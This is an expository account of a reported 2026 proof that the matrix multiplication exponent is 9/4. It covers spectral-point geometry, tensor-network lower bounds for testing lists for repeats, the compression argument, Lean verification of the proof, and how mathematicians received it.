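The centre of the tripod holds no leg of the matrix multiplication tensor, so a spectral point for three legs does not by itself show whether there is a centre. An extension of a spectral point φ is a spectral point for more legs that agrees with φ on every tensor using only the old legs. Extensions always exist, because one can put all the new legs at the site of an old leg. The exact extension theorem (Theorem 5.1 of the exponent paper) describes which prices are possible for tensors that use the new legs, so it can be used to decide whether there is a centre.

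Let U be a tensor on the old and new legs together. Applying to each new leg a linear map with a single output closes that leg and leaves a tensor on the old legs, whose price φ already fixes. The maps may also act on many copies of U at once. Let β(U) be the highest price per copy of U that can be approached in this way. The theorem says that

β(U) = the lowest price that any extension of φ gives to U.

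One half of the theorem follows from the definitions. Closing legs is a restriction, so every extension gives U at least the price of what remains after the legs are closed. The other half, that some extension gives U no more than this price, is harder to prove.

The theorem also covers several price limits at once. There is an extension at which the price of U₁ is at most b₁, the price of U₂ is at most b₂, and so on, exactly when β of every finite product of these tensors, with repetitions allowed, is at most the sum of the corresponding limits. The condition has to include products because each limit might be met by some extension while no single extension meets them all.

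The midpoint between two legs is a simple example. Suppose legs 1 and 2 are at distance D, and we want a site z at distance at most D/2 from both. Each product to check has m wires from z to leg 1 and n wires from z to leg 2. Closing z leaves a matrix with 2ᵐ rows on leg 1 and 2ⁿ columns on leg 2. Its rank is at most the smaller of 2ᵐ and 2ⁿ, so its price is at most D times the smaller of m and n, which is at most (m + n)D/2. This bound holds for every product, so z exists, and by the triangle inequality its distance from each leg is exactly D/2. Repeated halving, with limits added, gives a path of length D between the two legs.

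For three legs we can look for a site at distance at most s₁ from leg 1, s₂ from leg 2 and s₃ from leg 3. If a, b and c wires run from the new site to the three legs, closing the site can produce any tensor with 2ᵃ, 2ᵇ and 2ᶜ positions. The site exists exactly when every such tensor costs at most

s₁a + s₂b + s₃c.

The flat triangle with sides of length 2 fails this test for s₁ = s₂ = s₃ = 1. Its best meeting point is its center, which is about 1.155 from each corner.

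The quantum functionals pass the test with s₁ = θ₁, s₂ = θ₂ and s₃ = θ₃, because the entropy of a leg with 2ᵃ positions is at most a. Their legs are therefore the tips of a tripod with arms of lengths θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, and the distance between tips i and j is θᵢ + θⱼ, the length of the path through the centre. The price of their common bit is 1, the sum of the arm lengths. With equal weights, and all lengths and prices multiplied by 3, the arms have length 1 and the common bit has price 3. These tripods have the same shape as the one that gives 9/4, but their common bit has a higher price.

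| Placement of the three legs | Sum of distances | Common bit | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two legs at one site, the third at distance 2 (a flattening rank) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat triangle with sides of length 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Tripod with arms of length 1, quantum functional | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Tripod with arms of length 1, OpenAI's exponent paper | 6 | 8/3 | 9/4 |

A similar range is available for unequal arms. With arms s₁, s₂ and s₃, the distances add up to 2(s₁ + s₂ + s₃), and the limit δ ≤ L/2 is the sum of the arms. Choosing the best vector in the October constraint gives the lower limit, so altogether

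s₁ + s₂ + s₃ − 1/(1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + 1/s₃) ≤ δ ≤ s₁ + s₂ + s₃.

With arms of length 1, the subtracted term is 1/3. It tends to 0 as the length of one arm tends to 0, so the exponent in that limit is 2 whatever the other two lengths are. Any three distances that satisfy the triangle inequality can be written as sums of arm lengths in this way, even if the space has no centre. Zhou determined all the possible prices of three wires over every field, which means in terms of arms that every δ in this range occurs. Unequal arms with the smallest possible δ give the exponents for rectangular matrices.

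### Where the hard networks enter

The extension and CAT(0) theorems apply to both the older spectral points and the new ones. They describe how prices relate to one another, but they don't determine whether the price of a tripod's common bit can be less than the sum of the arms. Settling that requires the argument by contradiction, which Maier outlines.

If ω were 2.24, then by Strassen's duality theorem no spectral point could give the three wires prices that sum to more than 2.24. The common bit would then have a price of at least 6/2.24 ≈ 2.679 on every tripod with arms of length 1, in every spectral space. The October constraint requires only 8/3 ≈ 2.667, so a faster algorithm would raise the minimum price of the common bit on every tripod.

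Duality turns an inequality that holds at every spectral point into linear maps between large powers of tensors. The extension theorem does the same for networks, which have inner nodes as well as outer legs. Zhou combines the two into a test for whether a network U can produce a tensor T on the outer legs, in the limit of many copies and with negligible overhead. This is possible exactly when, at every spectral point for the outer legs, the price of T is at most β(U).

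If U consists only of wires, β(U) is the smallest total length the wires can have when the outer legs stay at their sites and the inner nodes can be placed anywhere. In this total, the length of a wire with q values is multiplied by log₂q. The inner nodes can stay inside the convex hull of the outer legs, because moving each one to the nearest point of the hull does not lengthen any wire.

With two outer legs, the hull is a segment. For any positions of the nodes, the average number of two-valued wires that cross a random point of the segment is the total wire length divided by the segment's length. Some point therefore has no more than the average number of crossings, and moving the nodes on each side of it to the corresponding end does not increase the total length. A minimum cut, which separates the two legs by removing as few wires as possible, thus gives a shortest arrangement. With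 three outer legs, the inner nodes can spread over a tripod or a flat triangle, and the shortest arrangement depends on the shape of the space.

An assumption about the price of the common bit on every tripod therefore gives a method for building networks. The proof applies this method repeatedly to compress networks for list distinctness until they are small enough to contradict the lower bound on their size.

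Once ω is known to be exactly 9/4, duality gives a spectral point at which the three wire prices add up to 9/4. The October constraint then determines each price. At this spectral point, the quadratic form of J − 2P reaches its minimum of 0 at (1, 1, 1), so every row of J − 2P adds up to 0. Each row sum is 3 minus twice the total price of the two wires at one leg, so the prices of the two wires at each leg add up to 3/2. Each wire therefore has price 3/4, and the three legs are equally far apart, like the tips of a tripod with equal arms.

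## Second part of the proof: networks that test whether a list has repeats

Prices don't count the linear maps in a restriction, however large the legs are. To reach its contradiction, OpenAI's paper also needs a measure that counts all the work in a computation, and it uses the size of a network of small tensors. The networks solve list distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all words in a list differ. For any fixed multiple of the input length, every such network is larger than that multiple once the list is long enough. A matrix multiplication algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 would make the networks smaller than this lower bound allows.

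### Networks of small tensors

A trivalent tensor network consists of small tensors, called nodes, with at most three legs each. Every leg holds one bit. An inner wire joins two legs, which must then hold the same bit. The remaining legs, called outer legs, hold the bits of the input. Each way of putting bits on the inner wires gives a product, obtained by taking each node's entry for the bits on its legs and multiplying these entries together. The network's value on the input is the sum of these products. The network represents the tensor whose entries are its values on all inputs.

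The smallest useful example tests whether two words of two bits, a₁a₂ and b₁b₂, differ. It has three nodes:

- The first node has legs for a₁, b₁ and an inner bit c. Its entry is 1 if c correctly records whether a₁ and b₁ are equal (1 for yes, 0 for no), and 0 otherwise.
- The second node does the same for a₂, b₂ and an inner bit d.
- The third node has legs for c and d. Its entry is 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise.

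For the words 01 and 00, the first bits are equal and the second bits differ. The four ways of choosing c and d give these products:

| c | d | First node | Second node | Third node | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 1, so the words differ. Over all inputs, the network represents a tensor with 16 cells, 12 of which hold a 1.

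Zhou measures the size of a network by adding up its nodes, inner wires and outer wires, which gives 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 here. For a network without idle parts, counting only the nodes would change the size by at most a constant factor, because no node has more than three legs.

In the example, only one choice of inner bits contributes to the sum, but in other networks many can. The entries come from a finite field, and over the field with two elements 1 + 1 = 0, so two contributions can cancel. This makes networks potentially more powerful than Boolean circuits, in which each gate computes one bit from at most two earlier bits. Zhou points out that an inner wire sums over both values of its bit, which no single Boolean gate does.

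Conversely, Go Check Yourself proved in Lean that a circuit with s gates and N input bits can be converted into a network with at most N + 3s + 2 nodes. Each gate becomes a node whose entry is 1 if the output bit is right for the two input bits. When several gates use the same bit, nodes with a 1 in the cells 000 and 111 copy it. These are the common bit on three legs from the first part of the proof. A last node keeps only the choices for which the circuit's answer is 1.

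### Testing a list by sorting it

For each whole number w, the list has 2^w words of 2w bits, so the input has

N = 2w · 2^w

bits. With w = 10, there are 1,024 words of 20 bits, or 20,480 bits in total. The tensor for this problem has one two-valued leg per input bit. A cell holds a 1 if the words in the corresponding list are all different and a 0 if any two are equal.

Both answers are common for random lists of words of this length. There are 2^(2w) possible words, which is the square of the number of words in the list. The expected number of pairs of equal words in a random list is therefore about 1/2, and the chance that the list has no repeats is about 61 percent.

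The direct test compares every pair of words. There are 2^(w−1) · (2^w − 1) pairs, and comparing each pair takes about 4w gates, which comes to 2^w − 1 gates per input bit. This is exponential in w.

Sorting the list first takes far fewer gates, because then only neighbours need comparing. Maier gives a sorting network as an example of such a test. A sorting network is a fixed arrangement of comparators, each of which takes two words and puts the smaller one first. A comparator can be built from seven gates per bit position, four to find out which word is larger and three to exchange the words if necessary. For words of 2w bits, this comes to 14w gates.

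Kenneth Batcher's design from 1968 sorts 2^w words with w(w + 1)/2 layers of 2^(w−1) comparators. The total number of gates is

14w · 2^(w−1) · w(w + 1)/2.

Dividing by N gives 7w(w + 1)/4 gates per input bit. Comparing the neighbours in the sorted list adds about 2 more.

| w | List | Gates per input bit, all pairs | Gates per input bit, sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 words of 10 bits | 31 | about 54 |
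| 10 | 1,024 words of 20 bits | 1,023 | about 194 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 words of 40 bits | 1,048,575 | about 737 |

The circuit's size per input bit therefore grows like w². In 1983, Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi found a sorting network whose number of layers is proportional to w, so its size per input bit grows only like w. The constant factor is very large, but for very long lists this network has far fewer layers. Converting either circuit to a tensor network changes its size by at most a constant factor.

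### The lower bound for list distinctness

Theorem 2.2 of OpenAI's paper shows that the cost per input bit must grow at least like some positive power of w. In Zhou's statement of it, there is a constant η > 0 such that, for every sufficiently large w, each network over the two-element field that represents the list distinctness tensor has a size greater than

N · w^η.

Sorting uses networks of size proportional to Nw, so η can be at most 1. It may be very small. If η were 0.1, w^η would reach 2 only at w = 1,024, for lists of 2^1024 words. But w^η eventually exceeds every constant, so no family of networks can have size proportional to N. The conversion from circuits then gives a lower bound for Boolean circuits as well.

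The theorem also covers networks that test many lists at once. A joint test of t lists has the value 1 if none of them contains a repeat. The network's size is still more than w^η per input bit, however it shares work between the lists. This is much stronger than the bound for one list, because solving many copies of a problem together can take a smaller network per copy than solving one alone, as with 2 by 2 matrix multiplication.

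Flattening also gives lower bounds for networks. Suppose the nodes are divided into two groups, with the first half of the list attached to one group and the second half to the other. If k wires run between the groups, their bits can take 2^k combinations of values, so the matrix with rows indexed by the first half of the list and columns by the second half has rank at most 2^k.

For list distinctness, one can bound this rank from below with a small calculation:

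1. Split the 2^(2w) possible words into 2^(w−1) blocks of 2^(w+1) words each. Consider only lists in which the i-th word of each half comes from block i.
2. Such a list has no repeats exactly when the two words from each block differ. For one block, the matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else. Over the two-element field it is invertible, because it has an even number of rows.
3. For all blocks together, the matrix is the Kronecker product of these smaller matrices. It is invertible too, and it has 2^((w+1) · 2^(w−1)) rows.

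So at least (w + 1) · 2^(w−1) wires run between the two groups, which is slightly more than N/4. This bound is only a constant number of wires per input bit. No other division of the list can give a much larger bound, since one side always has at most N/2 of the input bits, and the rank is then at most 2^(N/2).

Using many divisions at once does not solve the problem either. In some graphs, called expanders, many wires cross every division of the nodes into two large groups, even with only three wires per node. A network shaped like an expander could therefore have enough wires for every flattening with only a constant number of wires per input bit.

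A counting argument shows that most Boolean functions of N bits require enormous networks, because there are 2^(2^N) such functions and far fewer small networks. But the argument does not identify any of these hard functions, and list distinctness is not among the hardest, because it can be tested with few operations by sorting the list.

According to Go Check Yourself, OpenAI's paper cites two companion preprints, labeled oaG and oaP, for this theorem, but the Lean proof derives the theorem without importing either. The theorem and its dependencies make up about two thirds of the Lean code behind the exponent theorem.

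The proof does not give a value for η because it argues by contradiction. If the theorem were false, then for every η > 0 there would be arbitrarily large values of w at which some network tests one or more lists for at most w^η per input bit. The proof shows that this cannot hold for every η, so some positive η must work, but it does not determine which one or how large w has to be. Go Check Yourself traces the constant to a Lean lemma with η = σ/15, where σ is another positive constant. The lemma uses proof by contradiction and the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without constructing them, so it does not give a numerical value for η.

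A lower bound on ω over finite fields implies the same bound over every field. A scheme that multiplies q by q matrices with r products is a solution to a system of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. If the system has a solution in the complex numbers, it has one in the algebraic numbers, which are the roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Reducing that solution modulo a suitable prime gives a scheme with the same r over a finite field. So an algorithm that beats 9/4 over the complex numbers would lead to one over some finite field. The Lean version of the theorem on lists therefore takes the field as a parameter.

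### What a faster algorithm would change

A matrix multiplication algorithm can be seen as a way to turn common bits into wires. A scheme with r products starts from the diagonal tensor of size r, which is equivalent to log₂r common bits. It produces the triangle of three wires with q values each, which is equivalent to log₂q two-valued wires along each side. In the limit of large matrices, an algorithm with exponent ω turns 100ω common bits into 100 two-valued wires along each side of the triangle.

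If ω were 2.24, then 224 common bits would be enough for the 300 wires, one fewer than with the October algorithms. On the tripod with arms of length 1, the 300 wires have total price 600, so each common bit must have price at least 600/224, the 2.679 found earlier. The same calculation for other algorithms gives the following values.

| Method | Exponent | Common bits for 300 wires | Lowest possible price of a common bit |
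|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 300 | 2 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 281 | 2.137 |
| Laser method, August 2026 | 2.371 | 237 | 2.530 |
| Polynomials, October 2026 | 2.25 | 225 | 2.667 |
| Supposed algorithm | 2.24 | 224 | 2.679 |

A tripod whose common bit costs 8/3 and the supposed algorithm cannot both exist, because 224 common bits would then cost only about 597 and could not produce wires worth 600. One can therefore prove ω ≥ 9/4 either by finding the tripod or by showing directly that the algorithm is impossible. OpenAI's proof does the latter, using the tripod as a guide to how much an algorithm would save.

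To turn a statement about prices into one about networks, treat the network itself as a restriction. Take all its wires, inner and outer, as separate tensors. At each node up to three wires end, and the node's table is a linear map that closes the leg formed by these ends. The tensor T that the network represents is what remains on the outer legs. Now put the outer legs at any sites of a spectral space and the nodes wherever one likes. Closing a leg cannot raise the price, so

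price of T ≤ total length of the wires.

The flattening bound is the special case in which the space has two sites at distance 1, so the total length is the number of wires between the nodes at one site and the nodes at the other.

This inequality gives lower bounds on networks from the values of spectral points. For the compression, the proof must instead use these values to obtain smaller networks. The exact extension theorem supplies part of this step through the test for whether many copies of a network can produce a given tensor. A faster algorithm would add an inequality that all spectral points must satisfy, so more conversions would pass the test.

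The extension theorem does not bound the size of the maps that close the legs, and these maps can act on all copies at once. Three wires end at a typical node, so with 20 copies its map takes 60 bits as input and has 2^60 entries, more than 10^18. Applying such a map does not increase the value of a spectral point, however large the map is. But in a trivalent network the map must be built from nodes with at most eight entries each, and a careless construction would enlarge the network by far more than the conversion shrinks it.

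The conversions also work only on many copies of a tensor at once, because Strassen's duality theorem and the extension theorem concern large powers of tensors. A compressed network therefore tests a whole batch of lists together, and a lower bound for testing a single list would not rule it out.

### Sphere tensors, sorting and table lookup

Each round of compression has to use the supposed algorithm to save wires and then turn the result back into a trivalent network, so that the next round can start from it. The sphere tensors, the sorting and the table lookup serve this purpose. In Maier's outline, the sphere tensors are part of what connects the geometric picture to the compression.

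Table lookup replaces a computation with a stored list of its results. A map that reads m bits has 2^m possible inputs, so one can store the answer for each input and fetch it when needed. A program can fetch an answer in one step. A circuit or network has fixed wiring, so each lookup must be able to reach every entry, and the number of steps it takes is proportional to the size of the table. A million lookups in a table with a million entries would take about 10^12 steps if each were done separately.

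Sorting makes it possible to do the lookups together. The standard procedure is as follows:

1. Put the table entries and the requests into one list, each labelled with its address.
2. Sort the list by address, with each table entry ahead of the requests for it.
3. Pass each entry along to the requests that follow it, up to the next address.
4. Sort the requests back into their original order.

For 2^20 entries and 2^20 requests, Batcher's network takes about 240 million comparators for each of the two sorts, or about 480 million in total. Separate lookups would have to go through all 2^20 entries for each request, which makes about 1.1 trillion entry reads. With sorting, the number of comparators per request grows with a power of the logarithm of the table size instead of with the table size.

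The proof uses sorting both to build a first network for list distinctness and to rebuild networks during the compression. Both uses add overhead, which is why the proof needs a lower bound as strong as w^η. Every network has at least one outer wire per input bit. If each round could shrink the network by a fixed percentage without overhead, enough rounds would bring its size below N, and this elementary bound would be enough for the contradiction.

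### One round, and why the rounds lead to a contradiction

A simplified model with invented numbers shows how a small saving can overcome the overhead. Let c be the cost of a network per input bit. Suppose that a round carries over the whole saving of the supposed algorithm, 224 common bits in place of 225, and adds an overhead h for sorting and lookup. The cost after the round is

c′ = (224/225) · c + h.

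With h = 1, one round lowers c from 10,000 to about 9,957, a reduction of less than half a percent. The next round lowers it to about 9,913.

The cost falls as long as c/225, the saving in one round, is larger than h. If the cost starts above 225h, which is 225 in this example, it approaches that value and never goes below it. A cost of 225 per input bit is no contradiction for small w. If η were 0.1, however, w^η would exceed 225 for every w above about 3 · 10^23. For w = 10^24, w^η is about 251. A network based on Batcher's design starts at a cost of the order of w² = 10^48, and about 24,000 rounds bring the cost below 251. The theorem on lists rules out a network with a cost that low.

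The actual compression need not follow this formula, but the model shows which properties the argument depends on. Each round gives a definite saving, however small, as long as ω is below 9/4 by some fixed amount. A smaller gap only means more rounds and a larger w. If ω were exactly 9/4, the factor 224/225 would become 1 and a round would save nothing.

The overhead may grow with w, as long as it grows more slowly than the lower bound. In the model, 225h has to stay below w^η. Since nobody knows η, the compression must be able to bring 225h below w^η for any positive η the theorem on lists might give. This is why a proof without an explicit η is enough. The lower bound on ω is exactly 9/4 whatever the value of η.

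The batches of lists also grow from round to round. If every round combined ten copies of the previous network, the network would test 10^k lists at once after k rounds, or 10^24,000 lists after 24,000 rounds. The argument still works because it compares the amount of computation per input bit, and the theorem on lists allows the network to share work across the batch.

For every exponent below 9/4, the supposed algorithm would lead to networks that cannot exist, so ω ≥ 9/4. The tripod with price 8/3 guided the construction, but duality supplies it only after this bound is proved. Duality also gives no formula for the price of every tensor placed there.

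## Late November and December 2026: how the proof was checked and received

OpenAI released the paper with a proof of ω = 9/4 in Lean, a formal language in which every step is spelled out. A small program called the kernel accepts a Lean proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, regardless of who or what wrote it. This check is very useful for a 111-page argument written by an unreleased AI model, because readers have no named author to ask about steps they don't understand.

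### What the formal theorem says

Maier read the file that states the theorem and found it short and readable. It describes programs as lists of steps. Each step adds, subtracts or multiplies two quantities, which can be inputs, constants or earlier results, and counts as one operation. Since additions count as much as multiplications, the textbook method for 2 by 2 matrices takes 12 operations and Strassen's method takes 25. Counting additions does not change the exponent.

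A program is correct only if every output equals the corresponding entry of the matrix product as a polynomial in the inputs. A growth rate ρ is achievable if there is a constant C such that, for every n, some program multiplies n by n matrices in at most C · n^ρ operations. The exponent is the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the achievable rates. By the theorem, the exponent is exactly 9/4 over every field. The same Lean code also proves exact exponents for rectangular matrices.

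The code behind the theorem is 257,771 lines long, too many for a reader to search for a hidden assumption or an altered definition. OpenAI therefore packaged the statement for Comparator, a tool that takes a challenge module, containing the definitions and the theorem without its proof, and a solution module, which supplies the proof. Comparator checks that the solution proves exactly the theorem in the challenge and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. *The multiplicative complexity of the three-bit low-half multiplier* (2026), an unrelated paper on a small multiplication circuit, describes a complete Comparator run, in which three separate checking programs (the Lean kernel, nanoda and con-ron) accepted that paper's solution.

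The three axioms underlie most of the mathematics that people write in Lean:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- When a relation sorts objects into classes, related objects give the same class, as 1/2 and 2/4 give the same fraction.
- One can choose an element from any nonempty collection, even without a rule for choosing it.

### Division and the bound for each size

OpenAI's written theorem applies to circuits that can divide, but the Lean theorem covers only programs that cannot. Maier points out that this makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions over infinite fields.

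As in the derivation of the finite bound, the method writes each input as a chosen value plus a new variable. It splits each intermediate result a into a constant part a₀, a linear part a₁ and a quadratic part a₂, and drops the higher terms. The finite bound required only a count of non-scalar gates. For the Lean theorem one has to count every operation:

| Old step | New linear part | New quadratic part | Operations |
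|---|---|---|---|
| c = a + b | a₁ + b₁ | a₂ + b₂ | 2 |
| c = ab | a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ | a₀b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₀ | 8 |
| c = a/b | (a₁ − c₀b₁)/b₀ | (a₂ − c₀b₂ − c₁b₁)/b₀ | 8 |

The constant parts are fixed numbers that one can compute in advance, so dividing by b₀ just means multiplying by the constant 1/b₀, and no division remains.

A program can compute xy in a roundabout way, as x/(1/y). This fails at y = 0, but substituting y = 1 + t and expanding around x = 0 and t = 0 avoids the problem. The first step gives 1/y = 1 − t + t² plus higher-order terms. By the last row of the table, dividing x by this gives the linear part x and the quadratic part xt. The quadratic part is the desired product, with t as the second input. Similarly, for matrices expanded around chosen values A and B, the quadratic part of (A + X)(B + Y) is XY.

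A program with s operations can be converted into one with at most 8s operations and no divisions. The factor of 8 does not affect the exponent, so the 9/4 lower bound also holds for programs that use division.

Over the field with two elements, a program that divides by y² + y has no starting point that avoids division by zero, because y² + y is 0 at both y = 0 and y = 1. As with the finite bound, one can expand over a larger, infinite field, which the Lean theorem also covers. This closes the gap for the exponent, although the argument is on paper and not in Lean.

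The Lean proof also omits the bound of n^(9/4)/2 non-scalar gates for each n, according to OpenAI's notes on the formalization, which Go Check Yourself cites. It does cover the long, unfamiliar argument for ω ≥ 9/4. A reader who trusts the Lean theorem needs only two short, standard arguments, Strassen's recursion and the expansion around a point, to get the rest of what the written theorem says about square matrices.

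### The outside rebuild

As of 30 November, Maier knew of no one outside OpenAI who had run the check. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself, a website that audits computer-checked mathematics, published the results of a full rebuild. It compiled the 592 Lean modules that contain the theorem and everything it depends on, using an unmodified copy of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It did not run any of OpenAI's build scripts, because such scripts can change what Lean compiles.

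Two programs then checked the result. One, leanchecker, runs the compiled definitions and proofs through Lean's kernel again, which guards against code that inserts a result without the kernel checking it. The other, nanoda, is a separate checker written in a different programming language, and it accepted all 95,910 declarations. A false theorem could pass both only if each checker had a flaw that let the same proof through.

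The audit found only the three standard axioms. OpenAI's code adds no axioms of its own, and it contains no unproved placeholders. (Lean users can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the rest of the file will still compile.)

Go Check Yourself also confirmed that the Lean code proves the theorem on list distinctness from Mathlib alone, without the companion papers that the written proof cites. Maier had said that experts would find the written proof hard to judge, partly because it relied on other new manuscripts. The two proofs are organised differently, so the Lean proof does not verify every lemma as worded in the written one.

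### What a machine check leaves to the reader

Lean's kernel can verify that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people have to check that the definitions describe the intended problem. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers translated into Lean, carries a warning that humans still need to verify that the formal statements match the original ones, even though the kernel has checked the proofs.

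The risk is greater in fields without standard Lean definitions. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (October 2026) mentions that its author knew of no established library for arithmetic circuits. The author had an AI model write the Lean code and inspected the definitions, but still cautioned that they were "a potential source of error". OpenAI's challenge file also has to define its own programs and their cost.

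Under some of Lean's conventions, a mistake in a definition can produce a misleading result. Mathlib, for example, sets the infimum of an empty set of real numbers to 0. If a mistake in the definitions made every program count as incorrect, the set of achievable growth rates would be empty, and one could prove that the exponent is 0.

The value 9/4 gives some protection against such mistakes. If the definition did not let programs reuse intermediate results, each of the n² outputs would need at least 2n − 1 operations of its own, because it depends on 2n inputs, and the exponent would be 3. If the definition allowed a different program for every pair of matrices, a program could contain the n² correct answers as constants, and the exponent would be 2. A formal proof of ω ≥ 9/4 alone would not rule out the first mistake, and a proof of ω ≤ 9/4 alone would not rule out the second, but a proof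 that ω equals 9/4 rules out both.

To know what Lean has proved, someone still has to read the challenge file, as Maier did. This is a small task compared with refereeing 111 pages. OpenAI's own record of the formalization lists its review status as "unchecked", according to Go Check Yourself.

Readers also learn little from a Lean proof about why the exponent is 9/4, because the kernel checks a routine rearrangement and the central idea in the same way. For the upper bound, they can turn to human accounts such as those by Pass, who also supplied a Lean proof, and by Doğan and colleagues. Zhou lists ten works that extended or simplified the October upper bounds. On 5 December, when the lower bound was eleven days old, its readers still depended mostly on OpenAI's text.

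### The withdrawn manuscripts

OpenAI's October release shows how much a Lean proof adds. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that by 10 October, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. It added that repairs are normal in research mathematics. According to Maier, the three withdrawn manuscripts were in algebraic geometry, and OpenAI withdrew them after a sign error was found. None of them had a Lean proof. A human can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean's kernel rejects it unless the error is already in the statement.

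Maier took the withdrawals as a reason to trust the formal parts of the collection more than the rest. By that reasoning, the exponent in the November paper is more reliable than any passage of its text. An error in the paper's account of the compression would be a flaw in the exposition and would not invalidate the theorem.

### Surprise at a lower bound

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described two shocks in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post of 25 November. One was that ω was finally known and was a rational number. The bigger one was that an AI could prove any lower bound above 2 at all.

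Aaronson had never expected such a proof to be "all that much easier than P ≠ NP", the conjecture that for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. Proving either one means ruling out every efficient method, including those nobody has thought of, and researchers had few tools for doing this for unrestricted computations. The value 9/4, however, was already a natural candidate because of the barrier Amanov and colleagues had found in October.

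Aaronson also recalled in the post that colleagues had often said they were extremely confident that ω = 2. He had been sceptical because there was no strong argument for 2, though he had no strong argument for a larger value either.

The theorem shared the field's attention with other new results. When it appeared on the evening of 24 November, Aaronson and some dinner guests were still trying to understand proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis already felt to Aaronson like the previous week's news. During dessert they found another OpenAI paper, which gave matching upper and lower bounds for the Fourier transform.

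### Readability and the manner of release

Maier thought the matrix multiplication paper explains its structure clearly but is long and new, and left experts in algebraic complexity to assess the central part of the argument. Aaronson thought that understanding the recent AI solutions might take years. The post's working assumption was nevertheless that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is information to the contrary, because the companies had repeatedly backed up their results with Lean.

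The same post answered critics who use small differences between a Lean proof and the written version, or unused Lean code, to deny that the problems are solved. The differences that Maier and Go Check Yourself identified support this answer for the exponent theorem, because division does not change the exponent and the finite bound follows by short arguments. The differences still matter to anyone who wants to cite the exact statement Lean checked.

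The computer scientist Henry Yuen had a similar reaction to an earlier OpenAI proof, about repeated quantum games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the proof was correct because there was supposedly a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it. OpenAI had also supplied a document about the model's reasoning, which Yuen found "interesting but opaque" because it went from stating the problem to the key construction by a leap of intuition.

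Leech and colleagues similarly complained that OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten of the proofs in the October release. They objected to the term "reasoning traces" for the accompanying material, which they described as compressed summaries of the model's attempts. They also wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the collection matched the original problems. They very roughly estimated that the computing for each result had cost between 100 and 1,000 dollars. At that price, a company can produce proofs much faster than specialists can read them.

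OpenAI had already addressed some of these points in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, its announcement of that release. It described the ten documents as summaries and promised to add Lean proofs to the repository as they became available. It had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and set up procedures for revising and citing the papers. It also promised better citations and exposition in future releases, and said it would pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results.

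On 24 November the new papers simply appeared on GitHub. Aaronson remarked that OpenAI and Anthropic no longer bothered with press releases.

Within days, Zhou, an outside researcher, had restated the paper's theory of spectral spaces and applied it to tensors with more legs. On 4 December, according to Go Check Yourself, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams pointed out in *New Scientist* that the paper's theorem on list distinctness has a consequence for ordinary Boolean circuits. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reported that nobody at OpenAI had noticed this consequence, though Proposition 2.3 of the paper does contain the step from circuits to tensor networks.

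## Late November and December 2026: what else followed from the proof

The new spectral points had settled the square exponent, and within two weeks mathematicians had used them to find exact exponents for rectangular matrices and for several tensors with more than three legs. They had also noticed that the theorem on list distinctness implies a lower bound for ordinary circuits of a kind researchers had sought since the early 1970s.

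### Rectangular matrices

Suppose the first matrix has size n^a by n^b and the second has size n^b by n^c. The exponent Ψ(a, b, c) is the smallest power such that about n^Ψ operations are enough to multiply them. Let r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ r₃ > 0 be the numbers a, b and c in descending order. Over every field,

Ψ(a, b, c) = r₁ + r₂ + max(0, (r₁ + r₂)r₃ − r₁r₂)² / (4r₁r₂r₃).

For square matrices all three numbers are 1, so the fraction is 1/4 and Ψ(1, 1, 1) = 9/4. If r₃ is 0, the exponent is r₁ + r₂.

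Uznański and Amanov and colleagues had already proved in October that this many operations are enough. Zhou credits the matching lower bound to Virginia Vassilevska Williams, while Wang and colleagues credit it to OpenAI.

The term r₁ + r₂ comes from flattening, since the largest of the three matrices has n^(r₁+r₂) entries. The fraction comes from the October constraint on the prices of wires. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the prices of two-valued wires for the indices with n^a, n^b and n^c values. Putting x₁ = 1/a, x₂ = 1/b and x₃ = 1/c into the constraint gives

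ap₁ + bp₂ + cp₃ ≤ (ab + bc + ca)² / (4abc).

The left-hand side is the price of the whole tensor, divided by log₂n. The right-hand side equals Ψ(a, b, c) when (r₁ + r₂)r₃ ≥ r₁r₂. If r₃ is too small to satisfy this condition, we can pad the matrices with zeros until (r₁ + r₂)r₃ = r₁r₂. The exponent for the padded matrices is r₁ + r₂, so the exponent for the original matrices is at most r₁ + r₂.

An important special case is an n by n^r matrix times an n^r by n matrix. For r ≤ 1/2, the difference (r₁ + r₂)r₃ − r₁r₂ is 2r − 1 ≤ 0, so Ψ(1, 1, r) = 2. For every r ≥ 1/2, including values above 1, the formula simplifies to

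Ψ(1, 1, r) = 1 + r + 1/(4r).

| r | Flattening bound | Ψ(1, 1, r) | Textbook method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3/4 | 2 | 2.083 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.125 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.083 | 5 |

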